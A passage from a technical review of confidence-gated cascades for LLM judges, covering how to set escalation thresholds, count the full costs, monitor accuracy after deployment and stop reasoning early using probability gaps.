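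However, both versions used the same threshold, and a stricter one after full reasoning might have escalated many of the same problems. If reasoning lowers the uncertainty of right and wrong answers equally, a new threshold is enough to correct for it, and stopping early helps only by saving tokens. If reasoning also changes how the answers rank by uncertainty, as it did in the image tests, no threshold can fully correct for that. The GSM8K results do not distinguish between these explanations.

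More reasoning does not always lower the escalation rate. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the gate escalated 79% of cases after full reasoning and 35% after early stopping. A developer therefore has to set the threshold on outputs produced with the same amount of reasoning as in production.

Farzaneh and Simeone's guarantee does not rely on calibrated probabilities. They test each candidate pair of settings, one for stopping and one for escalating, on labelled cases, and keep a pair only if the data rule out a success rate at or below the required minimum. They also limit the escalation rate. On MBPP, the required minimum was 69%. Because there were 45 candidate pairs, each test had to be strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false approval at 10%. A pair that solved 123 of 154 problems (80%) passed, while the local model alone solved 119 (77%) and failed. The guarantee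 holds only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

### Errors among the accepted verdicts

The overall calibration error can be low even when the accepted verdicts are badly calibrated. Suppose a gate accepts the top 20% of cases, with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 80% are perfectly calibrated. The calibration error over all cases is only 0.016, but 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong instead of the expected 2%. The developer should compute calibration separately for the verdicts the gate accepts.

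The accepted verdicts can also be calibrated on average but not within each kind of case. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups (2020)* studied classifiers that decline to answer when unsure, on five image and language datasets. Declining more often raised average accuracy but tended to widen the gaps between groups, and accuracy fell for some of them. The effect was strongest where the classifier had learned to rely on a spurious correlation, in which a feature usually accompanies the right label but does not determine it. Elaborate style is a similar feature for an LLM judge.

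The mechanism is easiest to see with a signed margin, which is positive when the verdict is right and negative when it is wrong. In this invented example, each group's signed margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The gate accepts verdicts with a margin of at least 2.2 in either direction, which is equivalent to a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Group's average signed margin | Accuracy, all cases | Share accepted | Accuracy, accepted cases |
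|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 29% | 69% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 29% | 31% |

The gate helps the first group more than the second, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. In the third group, most verdicts are wrong and the wrong ones tend to have larger margins, so keeping only confident verdicts removes more right verdicts than wrong ones and lowers accuracy. If the third group makes up a tenth of the cases and the first group the rest, overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 92%, which hides the third group's decline.

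Escalation is better for the weaker groups than declining to answer, because cases the gate rejects still get a verdict. Suppose a second judge is right on 95% of the escalated cases in every group. Final accuracy is then 96%, 88% and 77%, and the difference between the first and third groups shrinks from 44 points to 19. Most of the third group's remaining errors are verdicts the gate accepted, so a better second judge would correct few of them. If the same feature misleads both judges, the third group gains less.

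A single temperature for all cases does not help here, since it moves every group's threshold together. Separate thresholds can work when the system can identify the group before the verdict, for example by subject or by the difference in length between the two answers. The third group's accepted verdicts become less accurate as the threshold rises, so the system should escalate all of that group's cases or use a different first judge. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* took a more direct approach by training models to have similar accuracy across groups when no cases are declined. Declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy in every group.

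## How to set the threshold and count the savings

If developers know what an error costs, they can calculate the threshold from that cost. Otherwise, they can fix the share of cases to escalate, or limit how much accuracy the cascade may lose compared with using the expensive judge alone. These rules can give very different thresholds for the same two judges.

### A price for each error

Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ again be the chances that the direct and reasoned verdicts are right. If an error costs $L$ dollars and a reasoned verdict costs $k$ dollars, escalating a case pays when

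$$(c_1 - c_0)\,L > k$$

The developer estimates the gain, $c_1 - c_0$, by running both judges on labelled cases and comparing their accuracy in each confidence band. On the 4,850 items that Li and colleagues pooled, GPT-6 cost about 1.1 cents per item where JEV's confidence was below 0.9. Escalation breaks even when an error costs that amount divided by the gain.

| JEV's confidence | GPT-6's gain (points) | Escalation pays if an error costs more than |
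|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 14.5 | about 8 cents |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 5.6 | about 20 cents |
| 0.9 or above | −0.3 | no amount |

The threshold should be about 0.6 if an error costs 10 cents and about 0.9 if it costs a dollar. On this mix of items, a threshold above 0.9 would not be worthwhile at any error cost, because GPT-6 was no more accurate than JEV in that range.

If the second judge is always right, this is Chow's rule, with a fixed threshold of $1 - k/L$. When an error costs $5 and a check costs 50 cents, the threshold is 0.9. If the second judge is right on only 90% of the cases it receives, the gain in accuracy is $0.9 - c_0$ and the threshold falls to 0.8. A developer who uses Chow's formula with a fallible second judge will therefore escalate too many cases.

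High error costs can make a cascade not worth using. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared cascades with the large model Qwen3 235B on its own. When waiting time was ignored, the large model alone generally did better once an error cost more than 10 cents. If errors are expensive and the large model is better on nearly every case, the best gate escalates nearly every case, so the first pass is an added expense.

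The same reasoning applies to a cascade with several thresholds. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proved that when the thresholds are set optimally, an extra dollar spent at any of them is expected to raise accuracy by the same amount. If an extra dollar corrected two errors at one threshold and one at another, the developer could correct more errors for the same money by escalating more at the first and less at the second.

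### A fixed share of cases

An operator with a fixed budget can escalate, say, the least confident 20% of cases without knowing how much harm an error does. If all the cases are available at once, the threshold is the 20th percentile of their confidence. If they arrive one at a time, the operator can use a running percentile. Suppose the 20th percentile of the first 100 scores is 0.83. The gate escalates case 101 if its confidence is below 0.83. It then adds the score to the list and recomputes the percentile. Lewis-Lim and colleagues accepted the first 20 direct answers unconditionally to start the list.

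The weakness of this rule is that it escalates the same share of cases whether they are easy or hard. If harder cases arrive and every confidence falls, the threshold falls too, and the gate accepts verdicts that it would have escalated the week before. Tied scores can also make a budget impossible to meet. JEV's confidence was exactly 1 on 48% of the pooled items, so a threshold could escalate at most 52% of them or all of them, but not 60%.

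A single threshold can also escalate some kinds of case more often than others. Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, studied a cascade that fills in product details for an online shop. A single threshold would have escalated 14.5% of the small model's yes-or-no values but 48.3% of its free-text values. They instead set a separate threshold for each kind of detail, chosen to escalate about 20% of the values of that kind.

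This reduced escalations from 26.4% of cases, with one common threshold for all values, to 19.3%. Precision barely changed (81.7% to 81.5%), and recall rose from 84.7% to 86.2%. Recall may have risen only because fewer cases were escalated, since the large model missed more values than the small one. Equal shares are only a starting point, because under the cost rule the kinds of case that gain most from escalation should get more of the budget.

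### An accuracy tolerance

To save computation, the third rule picks the lowest threshold that keeps the cascade's accuracy close to the second judge's. Suppose the second judge is right on 90 of 100 labelled cases, and the cascade is right on 90 with a threshold of 0.95, on 89 with 0.9 and on 86 with 0.8. With a tolerance of two points, the developer would choose 0.9.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) used a similar rule with an accuracy floor for a system that extracts camera settings from search queries. Kotte converted the small model's average token margin into an error probability with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as uncertainty rises. The rule chose the threshold that cost least to run while keeping F1 at 0.91 or above. Kotte credits calibration with most of the benefit, but the step function keeps the cases in the same order, so apart from ties, a threshold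 on the raw margin could have escalated the same cases. The advantage over rival methods that used the same margin probably came from how each method chose its threshold.

Li and colleagues compared two versions of the tolerance rule. For each labelled case $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the second judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The *point rule* accepts a threshold if the average, $\bar d$, is at least −0.02. The *lower-bound rule* allows for the small sample and requires

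$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \geq -0.02$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of labelled cases. The left side is an approximate 95% lower bound on the true difference. Either rule picks the lowest threshold that passes, and escalates everything if none does.

Suppose that on 100 labelled pairs the cascade loses two that the second judge gets right and gains none. The average difference is −0.02, which passes the point rule. The standard deviation is 0.141, so the lower bound is

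$$-0.02 - 1.645 \times \frac{0.141}{10} = -0.043$$

or −4.3 points, which fails. One loss and no gains would also fail, at −2.6 points, and so would one loss and one gain, at −2.3. With 100 labels, the rule passes a threshold only if the cascade loses nothing or its gains outnumber its losses.

The point rule is much riskier than the lower-bound rule. Li and colleagues drew labelled samples from their 1,850 preference pairs 2,000 times, chose a threshold on each sample for the cascade from JEV to GPT-6, and tested it on the remaining pairs. With the point rule, the cascade lost more than two points in 44% of the draws with 96 labels and 50% with 384. More labels did not help because the rule selects the cheapest threshold within the tolerance, which tends to be near the limit. The lower-bound rule reduced the risk to 5.2% with 96 labels. Choosing separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench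 reduced it to 0.6%, and the median fee fell from 42% to 34% of GPT-6's.

These risks apply to new cases from the same two benchmarks, not to a changed workload. The formula is also too optimistic when the cascade and the second judge are right on exactly the same labelled cases, because the standard deviation and the lower bound are then both zero. Seeing no losses in 100 cases is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to 3%. To rule out a loss of more than two points with 95% confidence, the developer would need 149 labelled cases without a loss.

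### The frozen JEV cascade

Li and colleagues fixed the point rule and its list of candidate thresholds before looking at any held-out results. They applied the rule to 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. With GPT-6 as the second judge, the rule gave a threshold of 0.9. They tested this threshold, unchanged, on 1,610 other pairs, with JEV's probabilities averaged over both orders.

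| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | JEV's errors escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 82% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 90% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 85% | 41% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7, at 41% of the fee. This result mostly reflects RewardBench, which supplies 83% of the pairs and on which JEV alone was already as accurate as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, where the second judge is needed, the cascade closed most of a 12-point accuracy gap but saved only a third of the fee. An earlier version of the study tested the same policy on 510 of these pairs, 53% of them from JudgeBench. In that test, the cascade cost 57% of GPT-6's fee and was 0.6 points less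 accurate. Developers can therefore estimate their savings better by using the benchmark that resembles their intended workload, or by weighting the rows by its mix of cases.

Pooling hid a more serious failure when GPT-5.6 was the second judge. The point rule gave a threshold of 0.7, and over all 1,610 pairs the cascade was only 0.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone. It gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, more than twice the tolerance, because it escalated only 28.5% of the pairs. The labelled sample had too few JudgeBench pairs (32) to prevent this.

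GPT-5.6 was also more accurate than GPT-6 on the 4,850 pooled items and cost half as much. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 scored 91.2%, against 91.1% for GPT-5.6 alone, and cost $1.30 per 1,000 judgments. That is 17% of GPT-6's fee but about a third of GPT-5.6's. The saving from a cascade should be measured against the best single judge the developer could otherwise use, since switching to a cheaper judge needs no gate. Li and colleagues took this result from the same items they scored, so a new workload might need a different threshold.

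### Choosing the first judge

After seeing the held-out results, Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with seven other first judges, keeping GPT-6 as the second. The table shows JEV and five of those seven. "Change" is the cascade's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in points, and "fee" is a share of GPT-6's fee.

| First judge | RewardBench: accepted | Change | Fee | JudgeBench: accepted | Change | Fee |
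|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75% | +1.3 | 27% | 35% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | −0.1 | 62% | 8% | −0.7 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | +1.2 | 16% | 63% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | +0.5 | 14% | 80% | −4.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 55% | +0.3 | 45% | 20% | −0.4 | 81% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 76% | +2.8 | 22% | 34% | −6.7 | 66% |

JEV was the only first judge that kept the cascade within two points of GPT-6 and saved at least 30% of the fee on both benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini was safe but saved almost nothing on JudgeBench, because the gate accepted so few of its verdicts. The fees for Qwen3.5 and Skywork leave out the cost of the processors they ran on.

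Skywork, a reward model, was the best first judge on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the gate accepted about as many verdicts from Skywork as from JEV, but the loss was 6.7 points with Skywork and 0.7 with JEV. GPT-OSS and Gemini 3 Flash are harder to assess because the point rule set low thresholds for them, and the lower-bound rule might have avoided their losses by escalating more. The results therefore depend on both the judge and a risky way of setting its threshold. Li and colleagues did not test the cascade with the open decision models that matched JEV's accuracy, so JEV may no longer be the best choice.

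Bouchard derived a formula that shows what to look for in a first judge. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the first and second judges. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC of the first judge's confidence for its own correctness, and $A_2$ the AUROC of that same confidence for the second judge's correctness. Averaged over all escalation rates, the cascade's advantage over random escalation is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

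Suppose the first judge is right on 80% of cases, its confidence predicts its own errors with an AUROC of 0.85, and the second judge is right on 92%. If the first judge's confidence is unrelated to the second judge's errors, the average advantage is 5.6 points. If it also predicts the second judge's errors, with an AUROC of 0.80, the advantage falls to 3.4 points, because the gate escalates many cases that the second judge also gets wrong.

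Adding a third judge to a cascade rarely helps much. Bouchard built cascades from eight models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine confidence signals. At the same budget, the best two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. Allowing more than two models did not improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons, and added at most 0.43 points in the others. In simulations, a third model helped when confidence reflected only the current model's errors, but not when it also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

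When judges share many errors, even a two-stage cascade mainly saves money. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades starting with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points when the second judge was one of the cheaper language models, even when the thresholds were chosen using the answers.

### A live test on new workloads

Li and colleagues then ran the lower-bound rule live on two workloads where JEV was weak. One was PPE, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions from five benchmarks, and the other was a JudgeBench set with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fixed the whole procedure before making any calls and set each workload's threshold using 100 labelled pairs from that workload. The lower-bound rule gave thresholds of 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench, while the point rule would have given 0.9 for both.

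| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |
| Both (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on both workloads. This is unsurprising on JudgeBench, where the gate accepted only 18 of JEV's verdicts and the cascade could therefore differ little from GPT-6. On PPE, the cascade did better than GPT-6 on general-knowledge pairs and worse on mathematics and formatting instructions, and the differences cancelled out. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy on PPE runs from one point worse than GPT-6 to one point better.

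The rule escalated more pairs because the first judge, JEV, was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. This protected accuracy but removed most of the saving. GPT-6 later judged the accepted pairs too, so Li and colleagues could score other thresholds on the same outputs. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade would have escalated 60% of the pairs, cost 62% as much as GPT-6 alone, and lost half a point of accuracy, or three of the 570 pairs.

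The stricter thresholds cost about $2.26 more per 1,000 pairs and prevented about five errors, or 43 cents per error avoided. Three pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation is worth doing after applying any tolerance rule. If each error costs the operator only 10 cents, for example, the rule is too strict.

### Counting the full cost

Every case goes through the first judge, including the ones that the gate escalates. If the first pass costs $f$, the share of cases escalated is $r$, and an escalated case costs $s$ at the second judge, the cascade's average cost per case is

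$$f + r\,s$$

Some published savings omit the cost of the first pass on escalated queries. Kotte's large model cost 3.02 times as much as the small one, and the cascade's reported cost was 2.08 times the small model's, a saving of 31% over the large model. But Kotte's formula counts only the large model's cost for escalated queries. The reported cost implies that the gate escalated 53% of the queries, so the full cost was $1 + 0.53 \times 3.02$, or about 2.6, and the saving was about 13%. Mansoori and colleagues appear to omit the same cost, but the effect is much smaller because their large model cost 19.8 times as much as the small one. Including the first pass raises their cascade's cost from 4.6 to 4.8 times the small model's.

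When the same model gives both the direct and the reasoned verdicts, counting only generated tokens can be just as misleading. Suppose a judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300 tokens of reasoning, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A direct verdict costs 0.6 cents and a reasoned one 0.9 cents. A gate that sends 30% of cases on to reasoning cuts generated tokens by 70%, but its average cost is $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.87$ cents, a saving of only 3%. Many hosts charge less for reading the same prompt a second time, which would increase the saving.

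The share of cases escalated is also a poor estimate of the share of money spent. On the pooled items, a threshold of 0.9 escalated 23% of the items but cost 33% of GPT-6's fee, mainly because the gate escalated the long JudgeBench items most often. Longer reasoning on hard cases can widen the gap, as it did with GPT-OSS-20B. Savings also depend on the workload. When Chen and colleagues passed questions from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion one, they saved 36% of the computation on MMLU but only 4% on the harder GPQA.

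Escalated cases take longer than they would without a gate because they wait for both judges in turn. When Li and colleagues reran the frozen policy live on 510 pairs, the median time was 0.18 seconds for accepted pairs and 2.50 seconds for escalated ones, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. The median over all pairs was only 0.27 seconds because the gate escalated just under half of them (46.5%). In the test on new workloads, where the gate escalated 74%, the median was 1.87 seconds, compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 alone. When the escalation rate is near one half, the mean and the slowest 5% of times are more informative than the median.

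If someone paid $30 an hour waits 2.1 seconds for a verdict, the wait costs about 1.75 cents, roughly GPT-6's fee on those pairs. Starting both judges at once would remove the extra delay, but the operator would pay for GPT-6 on every case. The delay hardly matters for grading jobs that run overnight.

Labelling the cases used to set the threshold also costs money. In the live test, the cascade saved about $4.10 per 1,000 pairs. If 100 pairs were labelled by people at $2 each, the cascade would recover that $200 after judging about 49,000 pairs from the same workload. For a smaller job, running GPT-6 on everything would be cheaper.

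### Monitoring after deployment

Accepted cases get no second verdict, so the operator should send a random sample of them to human reviewers to find errors. Reviewing only complaints and borderline cases would miss the most confident errors. If reviewers find 5 errors in 100 accepted cases, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes roughly 150 reviewed cases.

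Running the second judge on the sample costs less than human review, but it cannot reveal errors that both judges make, which are common among the most confident verdicts. Combining the second judge's labels with human ones can help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) added labels from a language model to a limited number of human labels while monitoring a question-answering model. The added labels shortened the average time to an alarm after the questions became harder, and false alarms stayed below the 15% target.

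A small audit can miss a gradual change. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a change in an evaluation pipeline and tested monitors that used a strong judge on some or all of the cases. The monitor missed the change in 2% of runs when the strong judge checked every case, in 28% when it checked a fixed 30% of cases, and in half when it checked 20%. None of the monitors raised a false alarm. The change was hard to detect, and each run ended 900 steps after the change began, so longer monitoring might have caught it more often.

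The operator can track the escalation rate every day because measuring it requires no labels. A sudden rise suggests harder cases or a fault in reading the probabilities, and a sudden fall may mean that the judge has become overconfident. But a steady rate does not show that accuracy is steady. On RM-Bench, making the worse answer more elaborate would have raised the escalation rate at a threshold of 0.9 only from 44% to 52%, but would have more than doubled the error rate among accepted verdicts. If the threshold is set by a running percentile, the escalation rate stays the same by design, so the operator should watch the threshold instead.

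Before changing the model or the prompt, the developer can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases whose outcome, such as acceptance or escalation, differs between versions. Some of these differences are ordinary variation, since 1.4% of the pairs switched between acceptance and escalation when Li and colleagues reran their unchanged policy. The measure misses a changed verdict if the gate accepts both the old and new verdicts, so the developer also has to compare accuracy. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends grouping the test cases by risk, running each one several times and setting a limit for each group that triggers a review.

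A new model needs a new threshold even if it does the same job. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced the model in a document-retrieval system with a smaller one. With a threshold fitted to the new model, the miss rate stayed at 8.9%, but with the old model's threshold it rose to 15.4%. A gate also needs a new threshold after a change of prompt or workload, since either can change the margins and which cases reasoning fixes.

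Refitting the threshold is not always enough. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes moderate changes, which mainly distort the probabilities, from severe ones, which also worsen the ranking of cases. The developer can tell them apart by measuring the AUROC on newly labelled cases. If the AUROC is close to its earlier value, a new threshold should be enough. If it has fallen sharply, the gate needs a different first judge or another signal, and until then the safest setting is to escalate every case.

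## Using probability gaps to decide when to stop reasoning

A developer can use a gate once to decide whether a model should start reasoning, and a similar rule at many points during the reasoning to decide whether it should continue. Reasoning models write their reasoning between two markers and give the answer after the second, so the developer can stop the reasoning early by inserting the end marker.

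A stopping rule can use either of two probability gaps. The first is the gap between the candidate answers, measured by interrupting the reasoning and prompting the model for a trial answer. This is the verdict margin taken partway through, and it measures how strongly the model favours one answer. The second is the gap between the most likely next word and the end marker, which can be measured without interrupting the model and shows how strongly it favours writing more. A judge may strongly favour A when it is about to check its work, or be evenly split between A and B when it is about to stop.

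### Trial answers

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) took trial answers from Qwen3-32B as it worked on a word problem. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and total 162, and the question asks for Allen's age in ten years, which is 109.

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

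The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, so about half of its reasoning came after it had the right answer. But a rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would have stopped at 128 tokens and answered 99, which is Allen's age now.

Methods differ in when they prompt the model for a trial answer and what they measure in that answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes DEER as prompting for an answer when the model generates a word such as "wait", then stopping the reasoning if the average probability of the answer's tokens is high enough. If the verdict is a single token, this average is that token's probability, so DEER repeatedly applies a confidence threshold to the verdict.

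Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid generating an answer at all. After each line of reasoning, they insert the end marker on a separate copy and compute the entropy $E$ of the next token. They keep a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha E, \qquad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(E-M)^2$$

With $\alpha$ around 0.2, the rule stops reasoning when $V$ falls below a threshold. The rule saved 12% to 22% of tokens on two sets of mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. Because it responds to changes in entropy rather than its level, it can stop when the model is still undecided but no longer making progress. If two answers are equally good, a confidence threshold might never be met, and the model would reason until it finished or ran out of tokens.

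Most studies compare early stopping with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues also compared it with a fixed limit, which stops reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens. They counted a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the early answer was wrong, and required every rule to lose at most 5% of questions. A policy that could choose among four single signals, including confidence and agreement between trial answers, saved fewer tokens than the fixed limit in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. A signal that is sometimes high when the answer is wrong needs a strict threshold to stay within the 5%, which stops reasoning early on few questions.

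A small classifier that combined eight features saved more tokens than the fixed limit on some tasks and fewer on others. With Qwen3-32B, it saved 50.6% of tokens on GSM8K, compared with 33.6% for the fixed limit, but only 19.2% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, compared with 33.4%. Dong and colleagues trained it to predict whether stopping would lose a correct answer, not whether the trial answer was right. The two differ when the trial answer and the final answer are both wrong, because stopping then loses nothing. Training it on whether the trial answer was right reduced the savings in 11 of the 15 combinations.

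Trial answers also take time. In *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), DEER cut the average output on MATH-500 from 4,480 tokens to 2,601 but increased the time per problem from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. When Dong and colleagues used software that could start each trial answer from the stored reasoning, response time fell in proportion to the tokens saved. A developer should measure both token use and response time before adopting such a rule. Asking for trial answers mainly near the start may also help, because *GLOBE* (2026) found that they became a less useful signal as the reasoning got longer.

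### ThinkBrake

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, use the gap between continuing and stopping. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, their rule inserts the end marker if

$$\log \frac{p(y^*)}{p(\text{end})} \leq \tau$$

where $y^*$ is the most likely next token other than the end marker. For most models they set $\tau$ to 0.1, which means that the top token can be at most 10.5% more likely than the marker. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.40 and the marker 0.37, the gap is 0.08 and the reasoning stops. If the marker has 0.30, the gap is 0.29 and the reasoning continues. If the marker is already the most likely token, the gap is negative and the rule stops too. Checking only between sentences keeps it from cutting a step in half.

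The rule compares the marker's probability with the top token's because that is the hardest one to match. When the model's probability is spread over many tokens, the marker could easily match a typical one. If one or two tokens dominate, a marker that nearly matches the top token must have a high probability.

The logarithm matters here, unlike in a two-label verdict, because thousands of tokens share the probability. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.37 differ by 0.03, as do 0.04 and 0.01, but in the second case the model is four times as likely to continue with the top word as to stop. Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 79.7% across six mathematics and science benchmarks with the logarithmic rule and 65.2% with a rule based on plain differences. The plain-difference rule also cut 57% of tokens, compared with 26.5% for the logarithmic rule, so a stricter threshold might have closed some of the gap in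 scores.

Many of ThinkBrake's stops probably change nothing. The median entropy at its stops on mathematics was 0.018. If the top word and the marker had nearly equal probabilities, the entropy would be at least 0.69. So at more than half of the stops, the marker must already have had nearly all the probability. The model would have stopped there anyway, so the savings come from the other stops.

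To measure how much a perfect stopping rule could gain, Song and colleagues inserted the end marker after every sentence and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this raised average accuracy across mathematics and tool-use tests by 8 percentage points and cut thinking tokens by 72%. The deployable rule did much worse with the same model on the same four mathematics benchmarks.

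| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None (full reasoning) | 86.0% | 0% |
| Best point in hindsight | 94.4% | 54% |
| ThinkBrake | 80.4% | 27% |

Results were better in other tests. On tool-use tasks, ThinkBrake raised the same model's accuracy from 84.3% to 86.6% with 23% fewer thinking tokens. On mathematics and science, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B kept their accuracy with 16% and 8% fewer thinking tokens, respectively.

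The hindsight figure overstates what any real rule could achieve, because it counts lucky answers. If a judge choosing between two labels guessed at random at each of ten stopping points, at least one of its trial verdicts would be right 99.9% of the time, but picking out that verdict requires knowing the correct answer.

Song and colleagues attribute ThinkBrake's losses on hard problems to flawed reasoning after the model had found the answer but before the rule stopped it. Their evidence is that ThinkBrake usually stopped later than the hindsight rule. But full reasoning contains the same flawed passages and still scored higher, with 77.1% on the AIME 2024 competition problems against ThinkBrake's 67.2%. The reasoning that ThinkBrake cut off would therefore have corrected more answers than it made wrong.

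Models sometimes keep reasoning after the end marker is inserted. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, stopped four models early with DEER and looked for a second end marker in the answer, which they took as a sign of continued reasoning. They found one in 34% of answers from QwQ-32B and 16% from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but in about 2% or fewer from the other two models. Answers with a second marker were usually more than twice as long as those without. Savings measured only in thinking tokens, as in ThinkBrake, leave out this extra text. The developer of a judge can avoid the problem by forcing the verdict right after the end marker, as with a direct verdict.

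### Switching models within an answer

A rule can also hand the writing to a smaller model instead of stopping it. In *RelayGen*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) used the gap in plain probability between the two most likely next tokens to find passages that a small model could write. They measured this gap beforehand, rather than while the system was running, on 160 pieces of reasoning by a large model. For words such as "wait", "so" and "thus", they averaged the gap over the rest of the sentence, and if the result was clearly larger than the overall average, they put the word on a list.

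In use, the large model writes until it produces a word on the list. The small model then finishes the sentence, and the large model continues the reasoning from there. Once the reasoning ends, the small model writes the answer.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 95.3% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| RelayGen (32B and 1.7B) | 94.8% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 88.6% | 31.7% | 37.3% |

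The large model still generated about 70% of the tokens, and the system ran 1.29 times as fast as the large model alone. Switching at every candidate word, not just the selected ones, lowered accuracy to 60.0% on AIME 2025 and 57.3% on GPQA. That supports selecting words by the gap, although part of the drop may have occurred because the small model generated more of the text.

When an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the answers from Qwen3-32B's reasoning, 727 of 728 matched the answers Qwen3-32B gave itself. The written reasoning had already determined the answer, as it had for the judges whose verdict tokens had a probability near 1.

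This gap measures how predictable the next word is, which is only loosely related to whether the verdict is right. The gap is small when a model is choosing between "so" and "thus", but the model may still be confident in its answer. RelayGen's results therefore support using the gap to divide the writing between models, but not using it to decide when to stop reasoning.

### The answer now and the answer later

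Stopping raises accuracy only if the answer available now is more likely to be right than the one the reasoning will end with. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, write $\pi_t$ for the probability that the current answer is right at step $t$, and $\Phi_t$ for the probability that the final answer will be right. The expected gain from stopping is

$$\pi_t - \Phi_t$$

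This difference is the gain from escalation with its sign reversed, calculated partway through the reasoning. If further reasoning takes time or money, stopping can be worthwhile even when the difference is slightly negative.

Researchers often train classifiers to predict from partial reasoning whether the final answer will be right. These classifiers estimate only $\Phi_t$. Suppose two partial chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer, but the first one's current answer is 75% likely to be right and the second one's only 25%. A perfect classifier would predict 50% for both, so it can't distinguish them. With 100 cases of each kind, full reasoning gets 100 of the 200 right. Stopping only the first kind early and using its current answers gets 125 right, while doing so for only the second kind gets 75.

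Watching the forecast over time does not help, because an accurate forecast has no predictable trend. If the forecast is 50% and one could expect it to fall to 40%, it should already be 40%. This holds even when further reasoning is about to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The margin on a trial answer has the opposite limitation, because at best it estimates $\pi_t$. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points in a small DeepSeek model's reasoning where it had the right answer, and inserted a sentence that claimed an error and gave a wrong answer. Trial answers taken right after this sentence were correct 32% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. Stopping right after the insertion would therefore have returned a wrong answer in about two thirds of cases, and the model would have corrected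 nearly all of these by continuing.

To measure how often further reasoning spoils a right answer, the researchers took all 379 problems on which the same 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct trial answer in its first 2,048 tokens. They resumed the reasoning four times from the first correct trial answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96.4%, a loss of 3.6 points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer on 348 problems, so the whole loss came from the other 31. In practice, a stopping rule would also be applied to wrong trial answers, which this test left out and which further reasoning might correct.

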